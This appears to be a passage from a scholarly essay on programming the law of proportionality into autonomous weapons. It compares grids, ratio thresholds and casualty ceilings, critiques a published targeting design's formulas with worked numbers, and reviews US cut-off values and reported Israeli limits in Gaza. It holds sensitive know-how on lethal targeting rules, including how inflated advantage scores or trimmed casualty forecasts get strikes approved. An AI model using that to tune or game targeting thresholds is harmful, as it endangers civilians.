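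All three would count a rise in expected deaths against an attack and a rise in advantage in its favour. All three would rank A as harder to justify than B, and B as harder than C, but they agree on the verdict only for C.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* similarly reports that, in an experiment on targeted killings of suspected terrorists, the proportionality judgments of 331 lawyers and legal academics responded to relevant facts. The experiment concerned a particular policy rather than a number of permitted deaths, so it supports the shared direction but not a shared rate.

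*In Bello Proportionality*, the philosophical follow-up to the experiment by Statman and colleagues, draws a more radical lesson and proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. This might help an army choose and train the people who approve attacks, but it would not help a programmer, who still has to set a threshold, however virtuous they are.

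The discussions in Quebec fit the experimental results. Some experts had put the same hypothetical case to different militaries and received radically different answers. The group also considered an attack that would kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of Islamic State, and two junior commanders, but would also kill about 15 civilians, destroy a house and damage a nearby school. One expert felt there was no straight answer. Another wondered whether this showed that the law was imprecise, but most thought the law could work while leaving commanders some room for judgement.

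Training may bring officers' judgments closer together. The experts said that practising on scenarios and comparing answers gives officers common yardsticks, and that a comparison that seems unnatural at first becomes easier. An army might therefore develop its own exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage, but that rate would not determine what the treaty means. Some experts pointed out that if a force's own policies changed its legal standard, a careful force would be held to stricter law than a careless one.

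At least one writer, Thomas Hurka, has explicitly proposed a universal rate, though only for the advantage of saving soldiers' lives. He argues that a nation must weigh its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. On his view, killing 101 civilians to save 100 soldiers is not necessarily disproportionate, since the comparison can't be that precise, but killing significantly more civilians than the number of soldiers saved is impermissible.

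Zając applies this to a real case described by the lawyer Gary Solis. An American captain under fire, with two wounded men, tried other ways to drive the occupants out of a building and then fired missiles at it, killing a mother and child he knew were inside. Hurka's rate permits the attack if the two soldiers would otherwise have died, but would not have permitted it if two mothers with two children each had been inside. The captain's case is unusual, though, because both sides of the comparison were lives. As Zając says, commanders can often estimate how many people an attack will kill, but rarely how many it will save.

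### Comparing unlike things

The deeper cause of the disagreement might be that no exchange rate exists between civilian deaths and military advantage, so asking how many points a death is worth is like asking how many kilograms make an hour. The committee on the NATO bombing described proportionality as a comparison "between unlike quantities and values", and Solis writes that no matrix or formula resolves it.

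Without a common unit, harm and advantage cannot be compared exactly, but they can be compared well enough for the rule to be useful. Military manuals give examples that few people would dispute. Bombing an isolated fuel tanker in the middle of a densely populated city is disproportionate, but bombing an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the next field is not.

A weaker form of comparison may be enough. According to Gisel, armed forces have long used grids that rank harm and advantage separately, for example as low, medium or high. High harm for a low advantage immediately counts as excessive, while some other combinations go to a more senior commander. Arkin's table of military necessity works similarly. Van den Boogaard thinks three levels are too few for the variety of real attacks and proposes five: marginal, minor, medium, major and massive. Reasonable commanders may differ over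 combinations that fall between the permitted and the excessive, and none of them breaks the law by choosing either way.

Ordering the levels of harm and advantage leaves open which combinations are excessive. Three levels of each give nine combinations. If more harm can never make a forbidden attack lawful, and more advantage can never make a lawful attack forbidden, there are still 20 ways to mark the combinations as permitted or excessive. Agreement that high harm is excessive for a low advantage, and that low harm is acceptable for a high one, rules out only two of them. People have to choose among the other 18 by comparing harm with advantage in each combination. The grid replaces one precise exchange rate with a few rough judgements, which experts may find easier to make and to criticise.

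Somebody also has to decide where each level begins. One proposal that van den Boogaard quotes treats two to four expected civilian casualties as moderate and five or more as substantial. B's two deaths would be moderate and A's six substantial. A fifth expected death would move an attack from moderate to substantial, but five deaths and fifty would both count as substantial. Advantage is harder to sort because it depends so much on context. Van den Boogaard suggests that well-equipped armies could work out a method for each level of command, but warns that the results should guide commanders and not authorise attacks.

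Categories are especially awkward when success is uncertain. Van den Boogaard gives the example of US strikes in 2003 that aimed to kill Saddam Hussein but were based on very unreliable information and killed many civilians instead. Killing him would have been a very large advantage, so a grid that ignored probability might have allowed the strikes. A program with numerical scores can multiply advantage by probability, so that a one-in-twenty chance of 100 points counts as 5, but a category such as "massive" can't be multiplied. Van den Boogaard therefore treats the probability of success as a third factor beside harm and advantage, and notes that the Chatham House report (2018) instead includes likelihood when assigning weight to each side.

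Coarse categories suit a limit much better than a goal, because they can exclude an attack but cannot rank two attacks in the same category. Suppose B could be carried out in two ways, each worth 9 points, one with two expected deaths and the other with four. Both would count as moderate harm, so the grid would permit both. The duty to minimise harm would still require the attack with two expected deaths, and choosing it needs no exchange rate because the advantage is the same. To choose between B and C, however, a maximising program needs a value in points for 1.8 expected deaths, and experts cannot agree on one.

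Many of the Quebec experts found such grids useful as long as commanders still made the decision. An autonomous weapon may be unable to reach a commander when an attack falls in the doubtful zone. In that case, following the ICRC commentary's advice on hesitation would mean holding fire.

Zając suggests making more of the judgement in advance. Estimating the harm, assessing the advantage and judging excessiveness are separate steps that different people can carry out. Software could estimate the harm at the moment of attack, while a commander could sometimes assess the advantage and judge excessiveness hours or days earlier without making those judgements less valid. For conventional warfare, Zając proposes a "price tag", a level of acceptable collateral damage that people assign beforehand to each kind of military hardware. A commander who sets this level for a tank can compare tanks with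 civilian deaths directly, without using points.

Each price is still an exchange rate, though only for one kind of target, and it can go out of date. In Zając's example, a tank matters much more if it blocks the road that a major offensive is about to use. The price for ordinary tanks would then prevent the weapon from making some attacks that the law allows. If the price were raised for the offensive and the commander then chose another road, the weapon could make attacks that the law forbids until somebody lowered the price.

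## A published design that combines the tests

Kwik and colleagues combined most of these rules in a design for an autonomous targeting system, which they presented at a workshop in May 2022. They published a revised version as *Model of a Military Autonomous Device Following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023). The design uses vetoes, ratios and rankings together, and how it combines them matters as much as the choice of each rule.

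The design exists only on paper. Kwik and colleagues wanted to answer the objection that nobody could program distinction and proportionality, so they imagined a machine that takes over all of a commander's functions. They do not say how engineers would build each part.

### From a list of attacks to a list of scores

The design follows the targeting cycle, the series of steps that takes US and NATO commanders from a military goal to a strike and then to an assessment of its results. Before it applies most of the legal tests, the 2023 version prepares its data in five steps:

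1. List the available decisions. Each decision combines a target, a weapon and a method of delivery, so two ways of bombing one bridge count as two decisions.
2. Remove every decision aimed at a person or object that the law protects from attack.
3. Predict the possible results of each remaining decision, with their probabilities.
4. Score each result for military advantage and for civilian welfare.
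5. Multiply each score by the probability of its result and add up the products.

The step that removes unlawful targets is a veto. The workshop paper discusses distinction, but its list of software modules includes no filter for it, so a system built from those modules alone could select an attack on civilians. Option D is such an attack, and its ratio of deaths to points is slightly lower than B's, 0.214 against 0.222. If C's target were out of reach, D would have the lowest ratio on the list and the system would select it. The 2023 version removes D before scoring the options.

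Zurek and colleagues assume that this filter works. They expect software to distinguish military from civilian aircraft more easily than it can recognise who is taking a direct part in hostilities. Their filter returns only yes or no, so whoever builds the recognition software also decides how much doubt about a target is acceptable.

The prediction step also uses a threshold, t, which represents a reasonable chance that a result will occur. The system keeps only results whose probability exceeds t. Suppose A's six expected deaths stand for a one-in-ten chance of sixty. If the software splits that outcome into four versions, with 45, 55, 65 and 75 deaths and a 2.5 per cent chance each, a threshold of 5 per cent discards all four. A's expected deaths then fall from 6 to 0, and A passes any test of proportionality. Martin Smith's poisoned pills raised the same problem for people who ignore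 small risks. A programmer can avoid it by keeping every result in the sum, or by adding up the probabilities of similar results before discarding any.

Scoring also requires weights. Civilian welfare covers people's lives, health, possessions and infrastructure, while military advantage covers aims such as gaining ground and disrupting enemy activity. To combine these narrower values into the two broad ones, Zurek and colleagues rely on the weighting model in *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), a working paper by Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and van Engers. Giving homes and lives a single welfare score requires deciding how many homes equal a life, which the experts in Quebec could not agree on. The system makes that trade-off before it reaches the proportionality test, so someone who reads only the test won't see it.

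### A veto, a ratio or a ranking

With the scores in place, the system applies five more tests. It rejects any decision that fails one of them, then ranks the rest by military advantage.

| Part of the design | What it keeps | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction filter (2023) | decisions aimed at lawful targets | veto |
| Treaty test | decisions that use no forbidden weapon or method | veto |
| Commander's goals | decisions that reach a set minimum on every chosen value | veto |
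| Proportionality | decisions with at most p units of harm per unit of advantage | ratio, used as a veto |
| Minimisation | the decision with the least harm per unit of advantage | ratio, used as a ranking |
| Article 57(3) | the less harmful of two decisions with similar advantage | ranking with a tolerance |
| Final order | the decision with the most advantage | ranking |

With the treaty test, a weapon could block its own use if a treaty bans it, or if it is inherently indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering. Legal review should reject such weapons before an army adopts them, but Kwik and colleagues add the test in case one gets through.

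The commander's goals can exclude attacks that achieve too little. A commander can also set a minimum for civilian welfare, which caps the harm allowed in each attack. This cap applies alongside the limit that rises with advantage.

### The lawful attacks under the 2022 formulas

The workshop paper measures incidental harm directly, which makes its formulas easy to apply to the invented options. Its proportionality rule is

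expected harm ÷ advantage ≤ p

and its minimisation rule selects the decision whose ratio is lower than that of every other decision on the list. With p = 0.25, 9 points counted as similar to 10, and no treaty bans in play, the results are:

| Attack | Deaths per point | Proportionality | Minimisation | Article 57(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | fails | fails | fails |
| B | 0.22 | passes | fails | passes |
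| C | 0.07 | passes | passes | passes |

Only C passes all three tests, so the final ranking by advantage has no effect. The minimisation rule never leaves more than one attack to rank. It also makes the proportionality test almost redundant, because if the attack with the lowest ratio fails that test, every other attack fails it too.

The rule fails when attacks tie for the lowest ratio. If two attacks would harm nobody, both have a ratio of 0, so neither ratio is lower and the formula selects neither attack. The 2023 version allows tied attacks to pass, and the ranking by advantage then chooses between them. This version is therefore close to a lexical ranking of the attacks that pass the other tests, with the lowest ratio first and advantage as the tie-breaker.

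The workshop paper's formula for Article 57(3) has a different flaw. It compares two attacks, selects x if their advantages are similar and x does less harm, and otherwise selects y. That works for A and B, but when the advantages are not similar, the formula selects whichever attack is labelled y, so comparing B with C returns C and comparing C with B returns B. (The table assumes instead that the rule eliminates neither attack when their advantages are dissimilar.) Zurek and colleagues correct this by letting an attack pass unless another with the same advantage is better for civilians. They write of "comparable" advantage, but their formula uses an equals sign, so it would not compare A (advantage 10) with B (advantage 9).

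### How an attack nobody will use blocks another

Now suppose the commander sets a minimum advantage of 5. C has only 3 points, so it fails, and no attack remains:

- A fails proportionality.
- B fails minimisation, because C has a lower ratio.
- C fails the commander's goals.

Yet B is proportionate and achieves the commander's goals. Zurek and colleagues say that an empty list means no possible attack satisfies both the military goals and IHL. That would be wrong here, and a commander who relied on it would conclude that the law forbids B. The error could leave people exposed to whatever B's target was about to do, though it does not endanger civilians near the target.

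The fault comes from testing every attack against the full list. Proportionality, the treaty test and the commander's goals apply to each attack by itself, so their results do not depend on what else is available. Minimisation and Article 57(3) compare attacks, so an attack that has failed another test can still rule out a lawful one. An attack with a forbidden weapon could have the same effect as C. If it would destroy B's target with fewer civilian deaths, B would fail minimisation, even though the attack with the forbidden weapon would itself fail the treaty test.

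Running the tests in sequence fixes this, as long as the comparisons come last. The system first applies the commander's minimum, which removes C, and then proportionality, which removes A. B is the only attack left, so it has the lowest ratio and the system returns it. If minimisation came first, it would keep only C, and the commander's minimum would then remove C, again leaving no attacks.

The human procedure that inspired the design works in stages, from the goal to targets and then to weapons, and can loop back when something changes. Zurek and colleagues drop the separate stages and say that the tests can run in parallel. They value simple, fast testing because the system is supposed to keep running and reconsider its decisions as new information arrives. With the minimum at 5, this constant rechecking would make the system select B whenever C's target was out of sight and drop B whenever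 that target reappeared, even though it would never attack C's target.

Applying the tests in sequence does not by itself leave the final ranking many options to compare. If the commander sets no minimum advantage, the system still returns C, because the minimisation formula compares attacks on different targets, although Kwik and colleagues describe the duty in their text as a choice of weapons and methods. If the program applied minimisation only to different ways of attacking the same target, A, B and C would each pass that test, since each is the only listed way of attacking its target. Proportionality would remove A, and the ranking would put B above C. The program would return B whether or not the commander set a minimum, as long as the minimisation comparison left out any attack that had failed another test.

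It would also make the wording of the Article 57(3) test more important. If an army set p at 0.7, A would pass proportionality too, and the ranking by advantage would put it first. Only Article 57(3) could then require the attacker to spare the four additional people expected to die, and the 2023 formula would not do so because it requires equal military advantages, and these are 9 and 10.

Even for a single target, the option with the lowest ratio of expected deaths to points does not always cause the least harm. Among the four ways of carrying out B described earlier, the formula sensibly selects the small warhead at night, with 7 points and 0.5 expected deaths, over the smallest warhead, with 2 points and 0.4. But if a larger bomb offered 16 points and 1 expected death, its ratio would be 0.0625, lower than the small warhead's 0.071, so the formula would select the bomb and double the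 expected deaths. If the small warhead is enough to achieve the purpose of the attack, it is hard to call choosing the bomb minimisation.

### The proportionality formula of 2023

The revised article replaces harm with civilian welfare, which it describes as inversely proportional to harm. An attack passes the new proportionality test if

advantage ≤ p × civilian welfare

Take welfare to be 1 divided by expected deaths. Multiplying both sides by expected deaths gives

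advantage × expected deaths ≤ p

The 2022 rule limits harm divided by advantage. The rule printed in 2023 limits harm multiplied by advantage, so at a fixed level of harm, more advantage makes an attack harder to pass. The letter p also changes its meaning, and a value of 0.25 would now exclude A, B and C. At p = 20, the two rules compare as follows:

| Attack | Advantage × deaths | Printed 2023 rule, p = 20 | 2022 rule, p = 0.25 |
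|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | fails | fails |
| B | 18 | passes | passes |
| C | 0.6 | passes | passes |
| B, if it were worth 12 points | 24 | fails | passes |
| 1 point, 20 expected deaths | 20 | passes | fails |

The rules agree on A, B and C, so a programmer who tried only those three would miss the problem. In the last two rows, the printed rule rejects B when its value rises from 9 points to 12, but accepts an attack that kills 20 people for a single point.

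The result holds for any definition of welfare that depends only on harm, not just 1 divided by deaths. Under any such definition, fixing the harm fixes the right-hand side of the formula, and extra advantage can only push an attack over the limit.

This looks like a slip in the notation, because the article's text describes the rule correctly. It says that decisions are illegal if the harm is excessively high relative to the advantage, and it calls p the ratio that separates excessive from non-excessive decisions. The minimisation formula in the same article also treats advantage and welfare correctly, by multiplying them and keeping the decision with the highest product. Written in the same way, the proportionality test would be

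advantage × civilian welfare ≥ 1 ÷ p

With p = 0.25, an attack needs a product of at least 4 to pass. The products are about 1.7 for A, 4.5 for B and 15 for C, so A fails and B and C pass, which matches the 2022 verdicts. Reversing the inequality sign in the printed formula would not be enough to restore them. At p = 20, the reversed formula would pass A and reject B and C, because it would require a high product of advantage and deaths.

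The formula for treaty bans has a smaller flaw. As written, it checks whether any parameter in a shared set is forbidden, not whether the decision under review uses a forbidden one. If that set covers every weapon on the list, one banned weapon would rule out every attack.

For experimental evidence, Zurek and colleagues cite *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), a conference paper that Zurek, Kwik and van Engers wrote with Mohajeriparizi. It presents a formal model and an experimental verification that, according to the 2023 article, covers some of that article's tests. Experiments reveal a reversed proportionality rule only if they vary the advantage while holding harm fixed, or include an attack that does great harm for very little gain. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers returned to the subject in *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military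 Autonomous Devices* (2024).

### The case for explicit tests

Zurek and colleagues divide their system into two parts. A "cognitive" part recognises the situation, predicts results and scores them, and it may use neural networks whose workings are hard to inspect. A "reasoning" part applies the legal tests as written formulas. After an attack, an army must be able to establish why the system chose it, partly to investigate violations and hold people responsible. Written tests leave a record of which possible attacks failed them and on what ground.

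The division also lets engineers measure the accuracy of a camera or a prediction statistically, while lawyers and logicians examine the formulas. For example, anyone with the article and some school algebra can find and correct the error in the reversed proportionality rule. If a neural network had learned the same reversed rule from examples, engineers would have needed well-chosen trials to find it and might have had to retrain the network to remove it.

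Because the modules are separate, a commander could also delegate only the minimisation of harm to a drone and make all the other judgements in person, or use the proportionality module as an adviser. But a module that is correct on its own can still cause problems when combined with others, as B's rejection shows, so an army would have to test the whole system as well as each module.

The division is harder to defend for the scores. Zurek and colleagues argue that the law requires less transparency from the cognitive part because it does not require a commander to explain every weight. They imagine the enemy's high command meeting either in a hotel with civilians inside or in a museum full of art. Every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but equally reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack either building. A commander who decides to strike the hotel has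 to point to the expected advantage and harm and show that the judgement was reasonable, but is not expected to give a figure for each additional civilian injured.

That fairly describes how lawyers treat commanders, but a commander can answer questions about the particular case. The explicit test can show that B passed because 0.22 is below 0.25, but not why B was worth 9 points, and at 7 points B would have failed. If a neural network supplied the 9, nobody can read the part of the system that made the most important part of the legal judgement.

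Zurek and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say the main difficulty is evaluating advantage and harm, not the reasoning or balancing that follows, and they call this evaluation possibly "the most controversial element of our approach". They suggest that a commander could supply the scores, or the system could produce them from formulas people have written or examples people have labelled. They leave open whether the indirect influence of those people amounts to human control. The experiment by Statman and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that it does, because experts who disagree about how much harm is acceptable would probably also label the examples differently. A network trained on the average of their labels would return a single score that hides the disagreement.

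### Turning legal norms into specifications

Kwik has since worked on the step before the formulas, which is turning a legal norm into a requirement that an engineer can build or test. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a June 2026 presentation in Brussels, Kwik (2026) described two obstacles. The norms are abstract while the systems are technically complicated, and many of the people who must apply the norms lack legal training. These obstacles can lead to poor investments, reviews that overlook important factors, and features that do not comply with the law.

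The other obstacle is that a system's compliance depends on where and how an army uses it. Kwik takes the statement that an AI system is unlawful if it cannot distinguish civilians from fighters, and asks what follows if the army uses it only in a desert. The 2022 workshop paper made a similar point about the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israeli cities in the 1991 Gulf War. Such a weapon might pass a legal review if its designers intended it only for places without civilians. A specification such as "must recognise 99 per cent of civilians" is therefore incomplete unless it also states the conditions of use.

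Kwik proposes a toolkit for developers, commanders, operators, and the officials who buy and evaluate systems. It starts from high-level norms and identifies the variables that affect compliance with them, such as the presence of civilians, how fast the surroundings change, or the delay before users notice what an attack has done. It then explains how to evaluate each variable and how the variables relate to each other. Some involve trade-offs, some compensate for each other, and some are dangerous only in combination. Kwik planned to make the toolkit freely available in the last quarter of 2026.

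The approach is less ambitious than the model of 2022 and 2023, since it gives people a shared list of things to consider and leaves the legal verdict to them. It would not have prevented a reversed inequality, but it could lead a buyer to ask what happens when an available low-harm attack would not meet the commander's goals, because in that case two settings that each look reasonable interact harmfully.

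The ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) urges states not to expect too much of companies in turning legal texts into technical requirements or testing standards. The state must respect IHL whatever a company has built into the product. An army that bought a system based on the 2023 formula as printed would be responsible for the attacks the system let through, so its own lawyers and engineers would need to work through the formula with numbers before anyone switched the system on.

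## What very high and very low settings do

Extreme settings are the first to try because they show what a rule does when it gives civilians almost complete protection or almost none. Each of the three numerical rules has one setting: the weight w, a ceiling on expected deaths per attack, or a ratio threshold. Suppose that a system with a ceiling or a ratio threshold returns the passing option with the most advantage. The table shows what each rule returns with and without a separate test that first removes D, the attack on civilians.

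| Setting | What it does | Returned without D | Returned with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight near zero | makes harm matter only between options with almost equal advantage | A | D |
| Weight near infinity | puts the least harmful option first | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Ceiling of zero | removes every attack with any expected deaths | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Very high ceiling | removes nothing | A | D |
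| Ratio threshold near zero | removes every attack with more than a trace of expected harm | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Very high ratio threshold | removes nothing | A | D |

The three rules give the same result at very high and very low settings. At the permissive extreme, A's expected deaths hardly affect the choice, and the system attacks civilians unless a separate test prevents it.

The three strict settings hold fire only because every attack on the list endangers someone. Suppose the system also finds an empty lookout post, worth half a point, that it can destroy with no expected deaths. All three settings then choose to attack the post rather than C's target, which is worth six times as much, because attacking C's target has 0.2 expected deaths.

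Zając argues that autonomous weapons could still transform air and naval warfare even if they had to avoid any attack that might cause more than negligible civilian harm, because most air and naval targets have no civilians nearby. The same is true of targets in some deserts, jungles and polar regions. A pilot could fly a jet by hand over a city and let it operate autonomously elsewhere. The rule would have to allow negligible harm, since almost any explosion damages some civilian object, even if only a tree or a country road.

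The methods also differ at extreme settings in two kinds of case that the table leaves out. If two attacks each offer 10 points, but one has six expected deaths and the other has none, even a tiny positive weight selects the one with none. A very high ceiling or ratio threshold allows both, so the choice depends on their order in the list. If a bomb is already in the air and can only land in populated places, a very high weight selects one of those places, while a ceiling of zero returns no option.

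### Between the extremes

Relaxing any of the three settings moves the system from holding fire to C, then to B and finally to A. With the weighted sum, the choice changes only at weights of 15, about 3.33 and 0.25, so raising w from 4 to 14 doesn't change which of these options is chosen. The ceiling also works in steps, allowing C at 0.2 expected deaths, B at 2 and A at 6.

The rules differ more when the attack changes and the setting stays the same. A ceiling of 3 permits B equally at 0.1 or 2.9 expected deaths but excludes it at 3.1, however much advantage it offers. The next table shows roughly how many expected deaths B could have before the system switched to C.

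| B's advantage | Weight of 2 | Ceiling of 3 | Ratio threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 90 | 43.7 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 900 | 448.7 | 3 | 225 |

With the ratio threshold, permitted harm grows without limit as the claimed advantage grows. The weighted sum has the same weakness, since at w = 2 every two extra points of advantage offset one more death. Only the ceiling stays fixed, which protects civilians from inflated claims of advantage but also blocks an attack whose advantage really is enormous.

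Someone who wants an attack approved can therefore exploit each rule differently. Under a ratio threshold of 0.25, raising A's score from 10 to 24 is enough to get its six expected deaths approved. A higher score makes no difference under a ceiling of 3, but cutting the forecast from six deaths to three gets the attack approved. Zając cites Adil Haque's observation that commanders tend to overrate the advantage of the moves they prefer. He also imagines a pilot who wants a strike to go ahead and adjusts the casualty estimate to fit, perhaps unconsciously. Software would remove the pilot's bias from the calculation, but it would still use whatever advantage scores people gave it.

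People may agree about extreme cases even when they disagree about the cases in between. The lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck wrote that nobody can state that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając replies that reasonable people can agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is excessive in the overwhelming majority of situations, and that killing one usually is not. An army could use such cases to test a setting. If its system approved the first attack or refused the second in ordinary circumstances, the setting or the advantage scores would need correcting.

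### A thousand attacks

A ceiling limits the expected deaths in each attack but not the number of attacks. If a force makes 1,000 attacks, each with 3 expected civilian deaths, it can expect to kill 3,000 civilians without breaching a ceiling of 3. The weighted sum doesn't limit the total either. At w = 2, attack B scores 5 every time, so the system would carry out 1,000 attacks like B, with 2,000 expected deaths, if it found enough targets.

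If a ratio threshold limits every attack to 0.25 expected deaths per point, the whole series also stays within that ratio. But the threshold doesn't limit the total number of deaths, and the overall ratio means little unless the points can be added together. For example, destroying the first 100 radars might blind the enemy's air defences and leave the other 900 almost worthless. If analysts still give each remaining radar 10 points, the threshold will still allow 2.5 expected deaths for each one. Zając quotes a proposal by the lawyer Homayounnejad to program such changes in advance, so that the advantage assigned to a target depends on how many others the force has already destroyed.

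A designer can also limit the total expected deaths across a whole campaign. Suppose the limit is 300. Attacks like B would reach it after 150 strikes and gain 1,350 points, while attacks like C would reach it after 1,500 strikes and gain 4,500 points. Unlike a ceiling of 3 deaths per attack, the campaign limit therefore gives commanders a reason to save lives even in attacks that are well below the ceiling.

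Campaign totals have drawbacks too. Early attacks on minor targets could use up the allowance and leave none for an attack on a rocket crew about to fire on a town. A daily limit avoids this by resetting each day, but a limit of 50 expected deaths a day would permit 18,250 in a year. A designer could use both a ceiling per attack and a campaign total, and require a senior commander's review when the campaign allowance runs out.

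### What counts as one attack

Each of these limits depends on how the force counts its attacks. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, in a passage Zając quotes, holds that an attack carried out "in a concerted manner in numerous places" can be judged only as a whole. A number of states also insist on this. It would be hard to describe 1,000 strikes on unrelated targets over several months as one concerted attack.

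The definition of an attack affects ceilings and ratios in opposite ways. If a force plans to hit three buildings in one operation, with two expected deaths at each, the operation fails a ceiling of 3 when counted as one attack with six expected deaths, but passes when counted as three attacks. A ratio threshold instead gives planners an incentive to combine attacks. Attack A fails a threshold of 0.25 on its own, but if planners add seven attacks like C, the package has 7.4 expected deaths for 31 points, a ratio of about 0.24, and passes. A designer should therefore fix the unit of counting before anyone proposes an attack, and the strikes in a package should have a real military connection.

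A weapon taking part in a concerted attack usually can't apply the legal test to the whole attack, because it has information only about its own target. Homayounnejad argues that small units are in the same position and should avoid halting their part of an attack on their own judgement, unless the harm would be extreme. A commander who knows the whole plan would have to judge the total harm first, then give each weapon a limit for its own strike.

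No treaty sets a maximum for a whole war, and international lawyers have disagreed about whether repeated attacks in the grey area can together become unlawful. An army that sets a campaign total is therefore making a policy choice, but the commander must still judge a concerted attack as a whole.

### The US cut-off value

Armed forces have used numerical limits of this kind, but not always as vetoes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction for US forces, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, describes a "noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value". Before a strike, analysts estimate how many civilians would be killed or injured. If the estimate exceeds the cut-off, the command must send the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President for review, unless the rules of engagement delegate that decision. A former US official explains in BuzzFeed News'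 *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* that the value determined which level of commander had to approve a strike.

A strike above the cut-off could therefore still go ahead, and a strike below it could still be unlawful. The instruction states that its method neither limits nor increases anyone's rights and obligations under the law of war, and can accommodate policy limits stricter than the law. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* describes US rules of engagement as more restrictive than the law because they also incorporate policy.

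The estimates were much less precise than a figure such as 2.9 suggests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's method assumes that either all or a quarter of the people in an affected building become casualties, depending partly on how close the building is to the explosion. Twelve people in a house would count as twelve casualties or three. The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions, and unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians.

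These omissions can matter more than the limit. In March 2017 a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died, according to Defense Daily's account of a military investigation. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. Even a low cut-off would not have stopped the strike, because the forecast did not include the people who died.

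Peter Gersten, who headed a drone operations cell in 2001, told Defense Daily how the limits began. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards. US Central Command, which ran the war, then worked out limits in advance, partly so that commanders could overcome such objections. With a limit of six, a commander who saw four bystanders could strike, so on this account the limits permitted some strikes as well as preventing others.

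The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. It also varied with the target. Gersten recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. He later helped run the campaign against Islamic State and sometimes phoned the head of Central Command, General Lloyd Austin, at night to ask for a limit of 15. He said Austin agreed every time. If that recollection is accurate, the limit in those cases brought a more senior officer into the decision but did not prevent the strikes.

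David Deptula, a retired general, told Defense Daily that the policy of zero went far beyond the law and backfired by prolonging the fighting and giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that lower values produced better outcomes for civilians and made distant commanders think about the people on the ground. Deptula's objection applies to any strict limit if the enemy goes on killing people while an army holds fire. Both claims are hard to test by comparing periods with different limits, because commanders may relax a limit just as heavier fighting begins.

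The Pentagon stopped using the values in 2018, and a spokesman said it had found them neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, said one reason to distrust them was that the military was not checking its forecasts against actual deaths, so nobody knew whether the forecasts were too high or too low. This problem is equally serious for a weighted sum and a ratio threshold, since both use the same forecasts.

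A programmer could easily misuse such a cut-off value. An autonomous weapon without a radio link cannot request a general's approval, so if the programmer turned a cut-off of zero into a veto, the weapon would not carry out strikes that a senior officer might have approved. If the programmer treated a cut-off of 30 as permission, the weapon would strike below that number without the proportionality judgement that people still had to make.

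### Reported limits in Gaza

Reporters have described more permissive limits in Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. In +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described a program of that name that rated how likely almost every resident of Gaza was to be a militant. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior Hamas operative Lavender marked. They said it had previously allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. They added that the army had on several occasions authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander.

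The Guardian published an account that relied on the same six officers, so it is not independent confirmation. An extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets* describes allowances that the military authorised in advance for certain categories of target.

Israel's military, the IDF, replied to the Guardian that its procedures require it to assess the expected advantage and harm for each target individually, and that it does not make such assessments "categorically". It said it does not carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive. It also denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

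In December 2024 the New York Times reported similar figures. It found, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, that the military had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on many kinds of military target, even if this put as many as 20 civilians at risk of death. A limit on the number of people at risk differs from a limit on expected deaths. If 20 people each had an even chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would be ten.

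According to Dawn, the Times also reported that the military had removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war* reports that the high command approved a few strikes it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

The daily limit mattered because the list of possible targets was so long. +972's sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, although the IDF denied that such a kill list existed. A ceiling of 15 civilian deaths for each of them would permit 555,000 deaths, almost a quarter of Gaza's population of 2.3 million. This is the total that a ceiling per attack permits with a list that long and no overall limit, not an estimate of how many people died or of what anyone intended.

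The Washington Post gave figures from other sources. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, said that in 2014 the acceptable number was one civilian for a high-level target. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the number in Gaza at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member and far higher for senior ones. The IDF told the Post that its AI tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate.

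Outside counts of deaths cannot establish which limit applied to a strike, because the limit applies to the forecast made before the strike and the counts record the results. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* quotes the Times on Airwars' data, which included 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Some of the forecasts came from software. The Post reported that the software analysed drone footage and phone signals to count the civilians in an area, and +972 reported that automated counts of the civilians in each household were inaccurate.

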